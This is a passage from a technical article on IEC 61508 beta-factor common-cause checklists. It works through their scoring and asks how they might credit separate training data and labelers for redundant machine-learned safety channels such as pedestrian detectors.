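# Scoring data and annotation diversity in beta-factor common-cause checklists when provenance is unknown

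## What does a beta-factor checklist measure, and how is it scored?

A beta-factor checklist is a questionnaire for estimating the fraction of one safety device's failures that also affect a second device because of a shared cause. This fraction is called the beta factor, written β, and engineers use the checklist when there are too few failure records to calculate it. The checklist comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment meant to prevent harm, such as a shutdown valve in a chemical plant or the emergency brake in a car. Designers often install two devices that can each do the job alone, in case one fails. If each fails once in a thousand demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Real pairs fail together more often because they have things in common, such as a power supply, a cooling fan, a maintenance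 crew or a mistake in the specification.

Some safety functions now depend on trained models, which are programs that learn their behavior from examples. Two models may have learned from the same examples, or from examples that the same people labeled under the same instructions, so a mistake in the examples or labels can affect both models. The best-known checklist has no question about shared data or labeling. An assessor who wants to credit two models for separate data has to start from the existing method and work out how much such a question would be worth, and what to assume when there is no record that the data were separate.

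A car might have two pedestrian detectors, each with a camera, a computer and a trained model. Either one can trigger the brakes, so the system fails only if both miss the pedestrian. Engineers call each detector a channel, meaning one of several redundant components that can each perform the same safety function. They call the arrangement one-out-of-two because only one of the two channels has to work.

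### The β model

A common-cause failure is a failure of two or more channels from one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that engineers have studied such failures for almost five decades without agreeing on a definition. Engineers do, however, divide the shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the most basic cause that, if corrected, would prevent this and similar failures. The coupling factor is a property the channels have in common that exposes them all to that cause, such as the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location.

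Suppose the labelers for both detectors had a written instruction to skip any pedestrian more than half hidden by a parked car. The instruction is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both detectors learned from images labeled under it. Removing either one would protect the pair. A better instruction would help both detectors, and using a second, independently written instruction for one of them would make them less likely to miss the same pedestrians.

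A labeler is a person, team, company or model that assigns labels to training or test data. Annotation guidelines are written instructions for labelers on what counts as each class and how to treat doubtful cases. Provenance is the record of where a dataset came from, who labeled it, under which instructions, and how it was changed afterwards.

K. N. Fleming introduced the β model in 1975. It starts from the failure rate of one channel, λ, usually in failures per hour, and splits it in two:

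λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first term covers failures that stay in one channel, and the second covers failures that affect every channel. If a channel fails once per million hours and β = 2%, it fails alone 0.98 times per million hours and together with its partner 0.02 times. β is the probability that a given channel failure is a common-cause failure.

The small second term matters because redundancy does nothing to reduce it. For a one-out-of-two system that stands idle until needed, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure on demand as approximately

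[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that the system's self-tests do not detect, and τ is the time between full inspections. As channels become more reliable, the first term shrinks with the square of λ, while the second shrinks only in proportion to λ. With one such failure per million hours and a yearly inspection, fully independent channels would give a probability of about 0.000026. At β = 2% the probability is 0.00011, and the second term, which covers shared failures, contributes 78% of it. At β = 10% the probability is 0.00046.

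A calculation with more realistic inputs shows the same pattern. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a cross-industry functional safety group, gives a failure probability of 0.00129 for a shutdown function with three pressure sensors, a logic unit and two valves. Common-cause failure of the two valves accounts for roughly 0.0009 of that, using the workshop's formula and its β of 10%.

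The beta-factor model assumes that a common-cause failure disables every channel, which is accurate for two channels but overstates the danger for more. It also assumes that the channels are identical. For channels that differ, such as two detectors from different suppliers, Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that uses the geometric mean of the failure rates, so rates of 1 and 4 per million hours become 2. They warn that the result may be unrealistic when the rates differ by more than about a factor of ten.

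Tying β to the hardware failure rate needs justification, because a specification mistake has no obvious connection to how often a circuit burns out. The checklist's text calls the justification "tenuous" but reports that the correlation appears in practice. It attributes the correlation to repairs and complexity. Equipment that often breaks needs more repairs, and each repair is a chance for a technician to make the same mistake on both channels. Equipment with many components also tends to be complex, which makes design faults harder to find.

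### The checklist and its editions

That text is Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 6, a guidance volume in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s general functional-safety standard. The annex is informative, so an assessor may choose another method, for example where failure data support a more accurate β. It covers hardware failures and explicitly excludes software.

The 1997 draft of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sets out the items, points, formulas and bands in full. The first published edition, IEC (2000), awards the same points as the draft for every item. Annex D of the current edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), is still a method for hardware, but it adds a table for systems with more redundancy than one-out-of-two. For a system that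 needs two working channels out of three, The 61508 Association applies that table by multiplying β by 1.5. The points and bands below come from the 1997 draft, so an assessor claiming compliance with the 2010 edition should take the numbers from the 2010 tables.

Voting on the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to the project entry for IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft sent to national committees, IEC (2025), has separate scoring tables for sensors and for logic, and new ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex semiconductors. According to IEC's list of changes, the third edition of Part 2, which contains the hardware requirements, introduces requirements on common-cause failures. None of the announced changes concern training data or labeling.

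### Items and points

Annex D contains yes/no questions in eight categories. Rausand and Lundteigen count 37 questions. The table in the 1997 draft and the first edition has 39, with the two extra questions under diversity.

An assessor separately scores the sensors, the logic subsystem (the electronics that decide what to do) and the final elements, such as valves and brakes. The logic subsystem has its own columns of points, while sensors and final elements share another set. The logic columns apply to the two pedestrian detectors. Under a note in the draft, programmable sensors count as part of the logic if they are in the same building or vehicle as the main logic unit.

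Each item can carry two values, X and Y. X points are for measures that automatic self-tests make more effective, and Y points are for measures that self-tests do not improve. Physical separation earns mostly X points because if a cooling fan fails and two separate computers overheat at different speeds, a self-test has time to catch the first failure before the second computer fails. Training designers to recognize common causes earns more Y points than X points.

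Adding up the logic columns shows which parts of the checklist carry the most weight. The totals include a few alternatives that cannot all be true of one system, such as low, medium and high diagnostic coverage.

| Category | Items | Logic X | Logic Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation/segregation | 5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Diversity/redundancy | 11 | 24.5 | 5.0 |
| Complexity, design, application, maturity, experience | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
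| Assessment, analysis and feedback of data | 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Procedures/human interface | 8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Competence, training, safety culture | 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Environmental control | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Environmental testing | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 39 | 62.5 | 50.0 |

A single item, testing the system against heat, vibration, electromagnetic interference and similar stresses, earns 20 points. Diversity, the largest category, contains the closest existing models for an item on separate labelers.

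| Diversity/redundancy item | Logic X | Logic Y | Sensor X | Sensor Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different electrical technologies (for example electronic and relay) | 7.0 | – | – | – |
| Different electronic technologies (for example one programmable, one not) | 5.0 | – | – | – |
| Different physical sensing principles | – | – | 7.5 | – |
| Different electrical principles or designs, including a different manufacturer | – | – | 5.5 | – |
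| At least three more channels than the function needs | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Exactly two more channels than the function needs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Low diversity (for example hardware self-tests on the same technology) | 2.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Medium diversity (for example hardware self-tests on different technology) | 3.0 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Separate designers who did not communicate during design | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
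| Separate test methods and people during commissioning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maintenance by different people at different times | 2.5 | – | 2.5 | – |

The three items about people are worth 2, 1.5 and 2.5 points in the logic columns, 6 in total, while different electrical technology alone is worth 7. The committee therefore gave more credit for using different technology in the channels than for using different people.

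These three items require more than different people. The designers must also not have communicated during the design, the commissioning staff must also use different test methods, and the maintenance staff must also work at different times. Each added condition removes another way for separate people to make the same mistake. By analogy, two labeling companies working from one annotation guideline would meet only the first condition of such an item.

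Annex D is less strict about proof. It requires documentary evidence for design reviews and the analysis of field failures, and training documentation for designers and maintainers. It does not require documentary evidence for the item on separate designers, though it is harder to check that two groups never communicated than that a review took place.

Several rules govern the scoring:

- An item earns its full points or none. The annex's own example awards half the maximum in several categories to keep things short, then warns that real assessments may not do this.
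- Every item that applies counts, even when one implies another. Channels in separate cabinets also earn the points for separate circuit boards.
- No category should supply less than one twentieth of the total. A system with 80 points should have at least 4 in each category, so that strength in one area does not hide neglect in another.
- Where an item depends on future operation, such as maintenance procedures, designers make a reasonable assumption and must tell the eventual user what to put in place.

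### From points to β

The basic score is the sum of the two columns:

S = X + Y

A table of bands then converts S to β.

| Score | β for logic | β for sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 120 and over | 0.5% | 1% |

This β applies to failures that self-tests cannot detect. For failures they can detect, the annex has a second and usually lower value, β_D, which comes from the same bands but a different score:

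S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y

Z is a credit for self-testing, between 0 and 2, that depends on what share of dangerous failures the tests find and how often they run. For logic, tests that find at least 99% of failures give Z = 2.0 if they repeat within a minute, 1.0 if they repeat every one to five minutes, and 0 if they are slower. At 90% coverage, the corresponding values are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Test intervals can be longer for sensors, where tests with 99% coverage still give 1.0 if they repeat every two days to a week. Z is above 0 only if finding the fault leads to a safe state before the second channel fails, through automatic shutdown or an equally dependable procedure, so a warning light that nobody acts on gives Z = 0.

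Z multiplies only the X points, which is why the checklist has two columns. The logic points total 112.5, so S can never reach 120, and a logic subsystem can reach the lowest band, 0.5%, only with credit for self-tests.

IEC's draft works through four cases. The first is a diverse system with good diagnostic testing, and its points break down as follows:

| Category | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Separation/segregation | 3.50 | 1.50 |
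| Diversity/redundancy | 14.50 | 3.00 |
| Complexity and design | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Assessment and analysis | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Procedures/human interface | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Competence and training | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Environmental control | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Environmental testing | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Total | 33.50 | 25.50 |

S is 33.5 + 25.5 = 59, which falls between 45 and 70, so β = 2%. The self-tests qualify for the maximum Z of 2, so S_D is 33.5 × 3 + 25.5 = 126. That is above 120, so β_D = 0.5%.

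The two values combine in proportion to the failures they cover. If each channel has one dangerous failure per million hours and the tests detect 99% of them, the common-cause rate is 2% of the undetected part plus 0.5% of the detected part, or about 0.005 per million hours. Applying 2% to all dangerous failures would give 0.02, roughly four times as much.

The draft does not break down the 14.5 and 3.0 points for diversity, but five items reproduce both numbers exactly: different electrical technologies, self-tests on different technology, and the three items about separate people. If these are the items the draft counted, removing the three about separate people lowers S from 59 to 53, which leaves β at 2%. It also lowers S_D by 15, to 111, which doubles β_D from 0.5% to 1%. Removing only the item for separate designers lowers S_D to 122 and changes neither β nor β_D.

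Because each band of scores has a single β, an item's effect on β depends on how close the rest of the score is to a boundary. Two points for separate designers cut β from 5% to 2% when they raise a system's score from 44 to 46, but they don't change β for a system at 59. Rausand and Lundteigen list this among the method's weaknesses, since a team that improves one or two things will often see no change in β and so has little reason to make the improvements. Any new item for separate data or labelers would have the same problem.

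In the same set of examples, two of the four cases describe redundant systems without much diversity, which score S = 44.5. The example table gives them β = 2%, although the bands assign 5% to anything below 45. In the case with poor diagnostics, S_D is also 44.5, and there the table correctly gives 5%. Since the bands are the rule, the 2% entries are best read as errors.

### Where the numbers come from

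All the points are based on engineering judgment rather than measurements. IEC said in its draft that this was because it knew of no data on hardware common-cause failures that could calibrate the method. It kept the remark in the first edition and added that it had also used judgment to divide each item's points between X and Y. IEC illustrates its reasoning with replaceable modules, which earn Y points because factory repairs introduce fewer mistakes than on-site repairs, and X points because quick replacement makes self-tests more useful. This is a sensible reason to give both kinds of points, but it does not explain the specific numbers.

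Annex D adapts a checklist that R. A. Humphreys published in 1987, adding the treatment of self-tests. Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce the older scheme. An assessor grades eight factors, such as separation, similarity and training, from "a" (worst) to "e" (best), adds up the weights for those grades and divides by 50,000. The worst grade throughout gives a β of about 30%, and the best gives about 0.1%. Those weights came from expert judgment too, but the older scheme had five grades for each factor, where Annex D has only yes or no. It also had no bands, so a change in any grade could change the result.

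Annex D's range is much narrower. According to a note to the bands, the maximum values are lower than engineers would normally use because the annex assumes that the designers have also applied the standard's other measures against systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or upkeep. A 5% β for a low-scoring logic subsystem is therefore not a worst case for equipment in general. The draft also says that β_D values below 0.5% for logic, or 1% for sensors, would be hard to justify.

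Rausand and Lundteigen add that the scores seem arbitrary and that many questions, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated", are hard to answer even for a system's own designers. They also note that some industries avoid diversity, despite the high credit for it, because two kinds of equipment are more complicated to maintain and make human error more likely. The 61508 Association reports that it typically sees engineers use the most conservative β values without a proper evaluation.

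## Can a checklist written for hardware be applied to trained models?

In the 1997 draft, IEC gives four reasons for limiting Annex D to hardware:

- The β model starts from the rate of random hardware failure, but shared failures of a whole system depend on the system's complexity, which may come mostly from its software.
- Reports of common-cause failures mostly concern hardware, since that is what matters most to hardware manufacturers.
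- IEC did not consider it practicable to model systematic failures, such as software failures.
- Part 3 of the standard, the software volume, has its own measures for making shared software failures acceptably rare.

IEC also warns readers not to treat the result as an overall failure rate that includes software.

A trained model's errors are systematic. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a certain image, it will miss that pedestrian every time it receives the image, even if the computer is replaced. A circuit burns out at some rate per hour, regardless of what is in front of the car. A model has no such rate, so it is not obvious what β would be a fraction of.

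IEC's position has hardly changed since 1997. In the 2025 draft of the third edition, Annex D still covers "hardware-related" failures, and IEC states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A developer can instead claim the target failure rate for a safety function by meeting all the standard's requirements. For software, these include requirements for the written specification, programming language, detailed design and module testing.

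Those requirements suit programs that people write line by line. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US scientific advisory body, points out that a trained model has a set of training examples instead of a written specification, and that this set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Two detectors trained on the same wrongly labeled images therefore share a fault that Annex D leaves out and that rules for written code are unlikely to catch.

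### Reading β per demand

A model's response to a given image is fixed, but the images arrive unpredictably. Nobody knows which pedestrian will step into the road next, or in what light. If a detector misses a fixed set of situations and those situations occur at random, its misses are also random and have a probability.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) class a sensor's probability of failing to detect a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop as the same kind of randomness as a brake failure. They describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They argue that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, handles such components badly because it calls for developers to fix every error they find, and testers will always find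 some pedestrian that a perception system misses.

Let p be the probability that one detector misses a pedestrian for whom the car must brake, and let each such encounter count as one demand. β is then the fraction of one detector's misses that also strike the other detector through a shared cause. For small p,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each detector misses 1% of pedestrians and 10% of those misses are shared (β = 10%), both detectors miss 0.108% of pedestrians. Shared misses account for 0.1%, and separate misses that happen to fall on the same pedestrian account for about 0.008%. Independent detectors would both miss 0.01%, about a tenth as many.

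This version omits two parts of the hardware method. The hardware formula includes τ, the time between inspections, because a failed circuit stays failed until somebody repairs it. A detector's miss lasts only as long as the encounter, so τ drops out. The credit for self-tests no longer applies either. It relies on one channel failing before the other, as with the failed cooling fan, but two detectors that both miss a pedestrian do so at the same moment.

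Researchers who compare trained models more often report a correlation than a β. The error correlation φ is 0 if two models fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two models with the same miss rate,

P(both fail) = p² + φp(1 − p)

Setting the two expressions equal gives

φ = β(1 − 2p + βp) / (1 − p)

When misses are rare, φ and β are nearly equal. At p = 1% and β = 10%, φ is 9.9%. At p = 20%, which is common in research on difficult images, the same β gives a φ of 7.8%.

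A third quantity, the fraction of one detector's misses that the other detector repeats, is easy to confuse with both. Testers can count these repeated misses, and the fraction equals p + φ(1 − p). It includes misses that coincide without a shared cause. Two independent models that each get 10% of images wrong will share 10% of their errors by chance, although their β is 0. A coincident failure is any failure of both channels on the same input, whatever the reason, so an assessor has to subtract those that occur by chance before counting the rest toward β.

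Another example from Werling and colleagues illustrates that even a small β can dominate the result. A camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. From these counts, Werling and colleagues estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. They assume independence because the sensors work on different physical principles, and calculate that the system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, a hundred times as much data.

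If all three sensors shared 1% of their misses, calculated from the average of their three miss rates, the system would fail about 3.1 times in 100,000. Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their framework includes a later step for dependent performance.

### Why separately built models still fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written for NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the probability of coincident failure for ordinary programs. Some engineers at the time hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, and Eckhardt and Lee wanted to know how much less reliable the result would be if the versions sometimes failed together.

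Their model treats both the version a team writes and the input that version receives as random. For each input x, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Many teams would get an input with a high θ wrong, so θ measures the input's difficulty. Averaging θ over the inputs that occur in use gives p, the failure probability of a single version.

Now take two versions from separate teams. On any one input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

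P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, programs from separate teams fail together with probability greater than p², even without copying. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) gives φ.

With invented numbers for the two pedestrian detectors, the effect is large:

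| Situation | Share of encounters | One detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian half hidden | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| All encounters | 100% | 1% | 0.2% |

Both detectors miss the same pedestrian in 0.2% of cases, 20 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent. This corresponds to a β of about 19%, even though the detectors share no data, labelers or instructions. The highest β that Annex D gives for a logic subsystem is 5%.

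Difficulty varies by situation for real detectors. The National Academies report lists distant objects, low light, rain, fog and snow as cases where the image is ambiguous, and adds that trained models make more mistakes in situations that are rare in their training data. The mix of situations also differs from place to place, so the same pair of detectors can have a different β in city traffic than on country roads at night.

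Eckhardt and Lee assumed separate development, and their model has no term for shared data. The following extension is illustrative and does not come from their paper. Suppose the probability of a miss depends on the training data d as well as on the input, and both detectors learned from the same d. Then

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ) + E[Var_d(θ(x, d))]

The last term is how much an input's miss probability varies from one possible dataset to another, averaged over inputs. Giving the detectors separate datasets removes this term but not Var(θ), because half-hidden pedestrians are still hard to see.

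The earlier example of an instruction to skip half-hidden pedestrians shows the size of each part. Suppose half of all annotation guidelines contain this instruction. Detectors trained under those guidelines miss 35% of half-hidden pedestrians and other detectors miss 5%, so the average is still 20%. Two detectors with separate guidelines both miss the same half-hidden pedestrian 4% of the time, as in the table. With a shared guideline, this rises to 6.25%, the average of 0.35² and 0.05². Over all encounters, sharing a guideline raises coincident misses from 0.2% to 0.31% and β from 19% to 31%.

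In this example, an assessor with perfect proof of separate guidelines could justify lowering β from 31% to 19%. Going below 19% would take other evidence, such as evidence that different inputs are hard for each detector. The formulas describe an average over all the pairs that developers might have produced, so a particular pair may do better or worse, and its developers can only find out by testing it.

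Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately work in different ways. Each way of working has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. Suppose half of all encounters happen at night. Detector A misses 1.8% of pedestrians at night and 0.2% by day, and detector B does the reverse. Each misses 1% overall, but they both miss the same pedestrian only 0.0036% of the time, about a third of the rate expected if their misses were independent. β cannot describe such a pair because it cannot be negative.

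Negative covariance is probably hard to achieve with two ordinary cameras, because fog and parked vans obstruct both. It is more likely with sensors that work on different physical principles. Annex D likewise gives a higher score to different technology than to different people.

Testing and debugging two versions of a program makes each more reliable but may make them less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Developers of the two detectors would risk the same loss of diversity if they retrained both on the images that either one had missed.

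### An adaptation of the checklist to software

Nuclear engineers have built a β checklist for software. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) wanted to estimate shared software failures in digital reactor controls, for which they had almost no failure data. They started from Humphreys' method, the forerunner of Annex D. In 1996, V. P. Brand revised Humphreys' method for the Unified Partial Method, a British guide to assessing dependent failures, and Shorthill and colleagues follow Brand's grading instructions.

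They also considered a 1987 method by B. D. Johnston, but rejected it because one strong defense can hide many weak ones. An assessor gives each of 19 defenses a value between 0 and 1, with lower values for stronger defenses, and multiplies the values to get β. If 18 defenses are nearly useless, at 0.99 each, and the last scores 0.1, β is 0.083. Adding more defenses could distort the result further, which matters to anyone who wants to add a question about training data. Humphreys' method adds the points instead, so a good grade for one factor cannot cancel a bad grade for another.

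Shorthill and colleagues keep Humphreys' scheme, which grades eight factors from A (worst) to E (best), and divide the total points by 51,000 for hardware and 100,000 for software. The table lists the points for the worst grade in each version, then the grades and points for one of their software examples.

| Factor | Hardware, grade A | Software, grade A | Example grade | Example points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
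| Redundancy and diversity | 1,800 | 23,976 | A | 23,976 |
| Separation (hardware) or input similarity (software) | 2,400 | 23,976 | A+ | 10,112 |
| Understanding | 1,800 | 7,992 | A | 7,992 |
| Analysis | 1,800 | 7,992 | D | 45 |
| Human–machine interface | 3,000 | 11,988 | C | 379 |
| Safety culture | 1,500 | 6,993 | E | 7 |
| Control | 1,800 | 4,995 | D | 28 |
| Tests | 1,200 | 11,988 | C | 379 |
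| Total | 15,300 | 99,900 | | 42,918 |
| β | 0.300 | 0.999 | | 0.429 |

Humphreys chose his weights so that the highest and lowest possible β would match the dependent-failure values in the literature of the time, which set the hardware ceiling at 0.30. That ceiling is too low for software, because two copies of one program that receive the same input will fail together, so their β should be close to 1. Shorthill and colleagues raised the ceiling to 0.999 and left the minimum at 0.001. They also shifted the weights so that diversity and input similarity supply almost half of the maximum, compared with 27% for diversity and separation in the hardware version.

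Input similarity takes the place of physical separation. Shorthill and colleagues reason that a software failure needs both a hidden defect and an input that triggers it, and moving a computer to another room affects neither unless it changes what the computer receives. Likewise, two copies of one pedestrian-detection model in separate boxes will miss the same pedestrian if they receive the same image.

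The table's example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, read sensor signals and decide whether to shut down. All eight run the same software, so diversity gets an A, the worst grade. Each division has its own sensors, so there are four sources of input for eight processors, a ratio of 0.5. Shorthill and colleagues grade that A+, one step better than A, but their scoring guide appears to put a ratio of exactly 0.5 under grade B, which would make β 0.371.

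For two processors in the same division, which share their sensors, input similarity drops to grade A and β rises to 0.568. The hardware version gives 0.045 for all eight processors. Combined with the study's failure probabilities, this makes a shared software failure of all eight about 37 times as likely as a shared hardware failure.

Each full grade of improvement cuts the points by a factor of about 5.6, so a few bad grades can dominate the total. In the example, the bad grades for diversity, input similarity and understanding contribute 98% of the points.

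The method can give very different values of β for the two pedestrian detectors, depending on how an assessor grades the diversity of their models. Suppose the detectors have separate cameras and models from different suppliers, and get the same grades as the reactor example for the last six factors. An assessor who considers the models completely diverse would give them the best grade for both diversity and inputs, and β would be 8.9%. About 8 of those percentage points come from the reactor example's poor grade for understanding. Another assessor might decide that training on the same images cancels out the difference in suppliers and grade the models as having no diversity, which would make β 33%.

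The method has no rule for choosing between the two. Input similarity covers what the channels receive in operation, not what they learned from. Shorthill and colleagues come closest to addressing a shared labeling team when they remark that a software developer can act as a coupling factor by putting the same defect into several controllers, but none of the eight factors covers this directly.

Shorthill and colleagues had no data, so they adjusted the weights by judgment, and 0.429 is no better calibrated than a score from Annex D. They also restrict the method to identical components and leave pairs of different components, like the two detectors, to future work.

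Others in the nuclear industry avoid estimating β at all. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. Analysts who follow the guide assume that a shared software failure disables the entire safety system, with a probability of 1, and calculate how much the risk to the plant would rise. This means they don't have to justify an estimate like 0.429, but Bao and colleagues object that such a cautious assumption hides much of the safety that a digital system adds.

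### What current standards say about learned components

Standards bodies have started to cover trained models, but the public descriptions of their documents mention no β for them.

The 2024 edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, summarizes properties, risks and methods relating to models inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard a model, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements.

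ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts, is to set requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. According to its schedule, the committee vote on the third part, which contains examples of application, closed on April 11, 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, includes methods and architectures for models in safety functions in the first part's scope. Engineers are to use the first part together with existing functional-safety standards, so they would presumably still take β from a standard such as IEC 61508.

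ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the car industry's existing safety standards to machine learning. Werling and colleagues credit it with moving attention from code to data and tools. They also find that its users must already have divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each AI component, and they say existing standards do not explain how to do this for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision. This limitation affects redundant detectors because an engineer must know how often two detectors fail together before dividing an acceptable risk between them.

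The forthcoming third edition of IEC 61508 comes closest to accommodating trained models. The 2025 draft of Part 2 has a new mandatory annex on common-cause failure analysis, with a table of possible initiating causes that IEC calls "non-exhaustive". An assessor could reasonably add a shared labeling team or annotation guideline to the table. However, Part 2 covers hardware and whole systems, and an assessor using the checklist in Part 6 would still be unable to award points for keeping the labelers separate.

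## Do models trained on the same data fail on the same inputs?

Models that share training data usually fail together more often than models that do not, so shared data is a coupling factor. The benefit of using separate datasets depends on where the second one comes from. Two large samples from one collection give much the same result as a single shared sample. Data from a different source makes a bigger difference, but on one large image benchmark even the most different pair of models repeated about half of each other's errors.

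### How shared data leads to shared misses

Models trained on the same dataset can fail on the same rare case because the dataset has no examples of it. Suppose 1 street image in 100,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, and a pedestrian detector needs at least one such image in its training data to recognize a wheelchair user. A random collection of n images contains none with probability (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which is 37% for 100,000 images. If two detectors are trained on that collection, there is a 37% chance that neither can recognize a wheelchair user. If each is trained on a separate random collection of 100,000 images from the same streets, the chance that both collections lack such an image is 0.37², or about 14%.

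*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that for some tasks no training method can avoid this. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that every model fails on the case. In the wheelchair example, reducing that chance to 1% takes about 460,000 images, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 690,000.

When images come from the same streets, the chance of missing a case depends on the total number of images. A shared collection of 200,000 has a 14% chance of containing no wheelchair users, and so do two separate collections of 100,000 taken together. A second sample from the same streets therefore protects against missing cases no better than adding those images to the shared collection. A different source can help much more. Outside a hospital, where perhaps 1 image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user, a collection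 of 100,000 images would have less than a 0.01% chance of containing none.

Some errors depend on random choices during training, such as a network's starting weights. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining on the same data with new random choices can make joint failures of this sort much rarer. Retraining this way cannot fix errors caused by gaps in the data, such as a lack of examples with wheelchairs.

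Shared data can also contain a pattern that holds in the images but not on the road. If nearly every pedestrian in the collection stands on a zebra crossing, both detectors may rely on the stripes and miss someone who crosses elsewhere. Models can depend on the same pattern even when their inputs differ. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study from the insurance industry, trained eight models to predict Californian house prices, leaving a different input out of each. All eight had moderately to strongly correlated errors, and the correlation was strong among four models that still had longitude, latitude and median income, the three most predictive inputs.

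Duplicated records can also lead models to fail on the same inputs. Within one dataset, an image that appears fifty times counts fifty times in training, so both detectors fit its peculiarities. Two datasets can also contain copies of the same records, which makes them less separate than they look. Li and colleagues point out that companies may train networks on the same public image collections, such as ImageNet or Microsoft COCO. If both detectors' suppliers added the same public collection to their own recordings, the detectors would share that part of their training data, even if the rest came from different cars in different cities.

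Finally, both detectors can inherit a weakness from the same pre-trained model. Developers often start with a network that someone else trained on a large general collection, then continue training it on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. Two suppliers with no street images in common may have started from the same network.

### Separate samples from one source

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of sharing training records while holding the data source constant. They compared groups of models trained on the same n records with groups in which each model had its own n records from the same dataset. The datasets included records of 1,000 German credit contracts and US census answers from 3.6 million people. They used four kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

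The study divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected by chance. For two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians with β = 10%, this ratio would be 10.8. The ratio was generally higher for models trained on the same records than for models trained on separate records, but in some runs on the census data it was equal or lower. The gap closed as the datasets grew, because two large samples from one source are nearly interchangeable.

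The individual error rates were almost identical in both settings, so an assessor who looked only at each model's accuracy would miss the extra joint failures. The models in a group shared records but not labels, because each predicted something different about the same people, such as whether a loan was good or whether it exceeded a certain amount. The result therefore does not measure the effect of shared labeling mistakes.

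In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) similarly split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into halves, trained one network on each half and added the two networks' output scores. Across three versions of the network, the combined pairs classified 99.50% to 99.57% of test images correctly, compared with 99.51% to 99.61% for a single network trained on all the images. Splitting the data did not improve accuracy, but Doran and Reif did not report how often both networks in a pair failed on the same image, which is the figure that matters when either channel can trigger the brakes.

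The reported results are enough to calculate how often different networks trained on the same 60,000 images fail together. On 10,000 test images, a simple fully connected network made 160 errors, and a convolutional network, a type better suited to images, made 42. Both were wrong on 25 images, or 60% of the convolutional network's errors, while chance would predict fewer than one. The convolutional network and a slightly different version of it, which made 49 errors, were both wrong on 24 images, almost the same number.

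The error correlation φ was nevertheless only 0.30 for the first pair, compared with 0.53 for the second, because the fully connected network made many extra errors of its own. Those errors lower φ without making the pair any safer. If a checklist gives a better score for a low φ or β, the worse network's extra errors would improve the score, so an assessor also has to look at the rate of joint failures.

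### Different architectures and different sources

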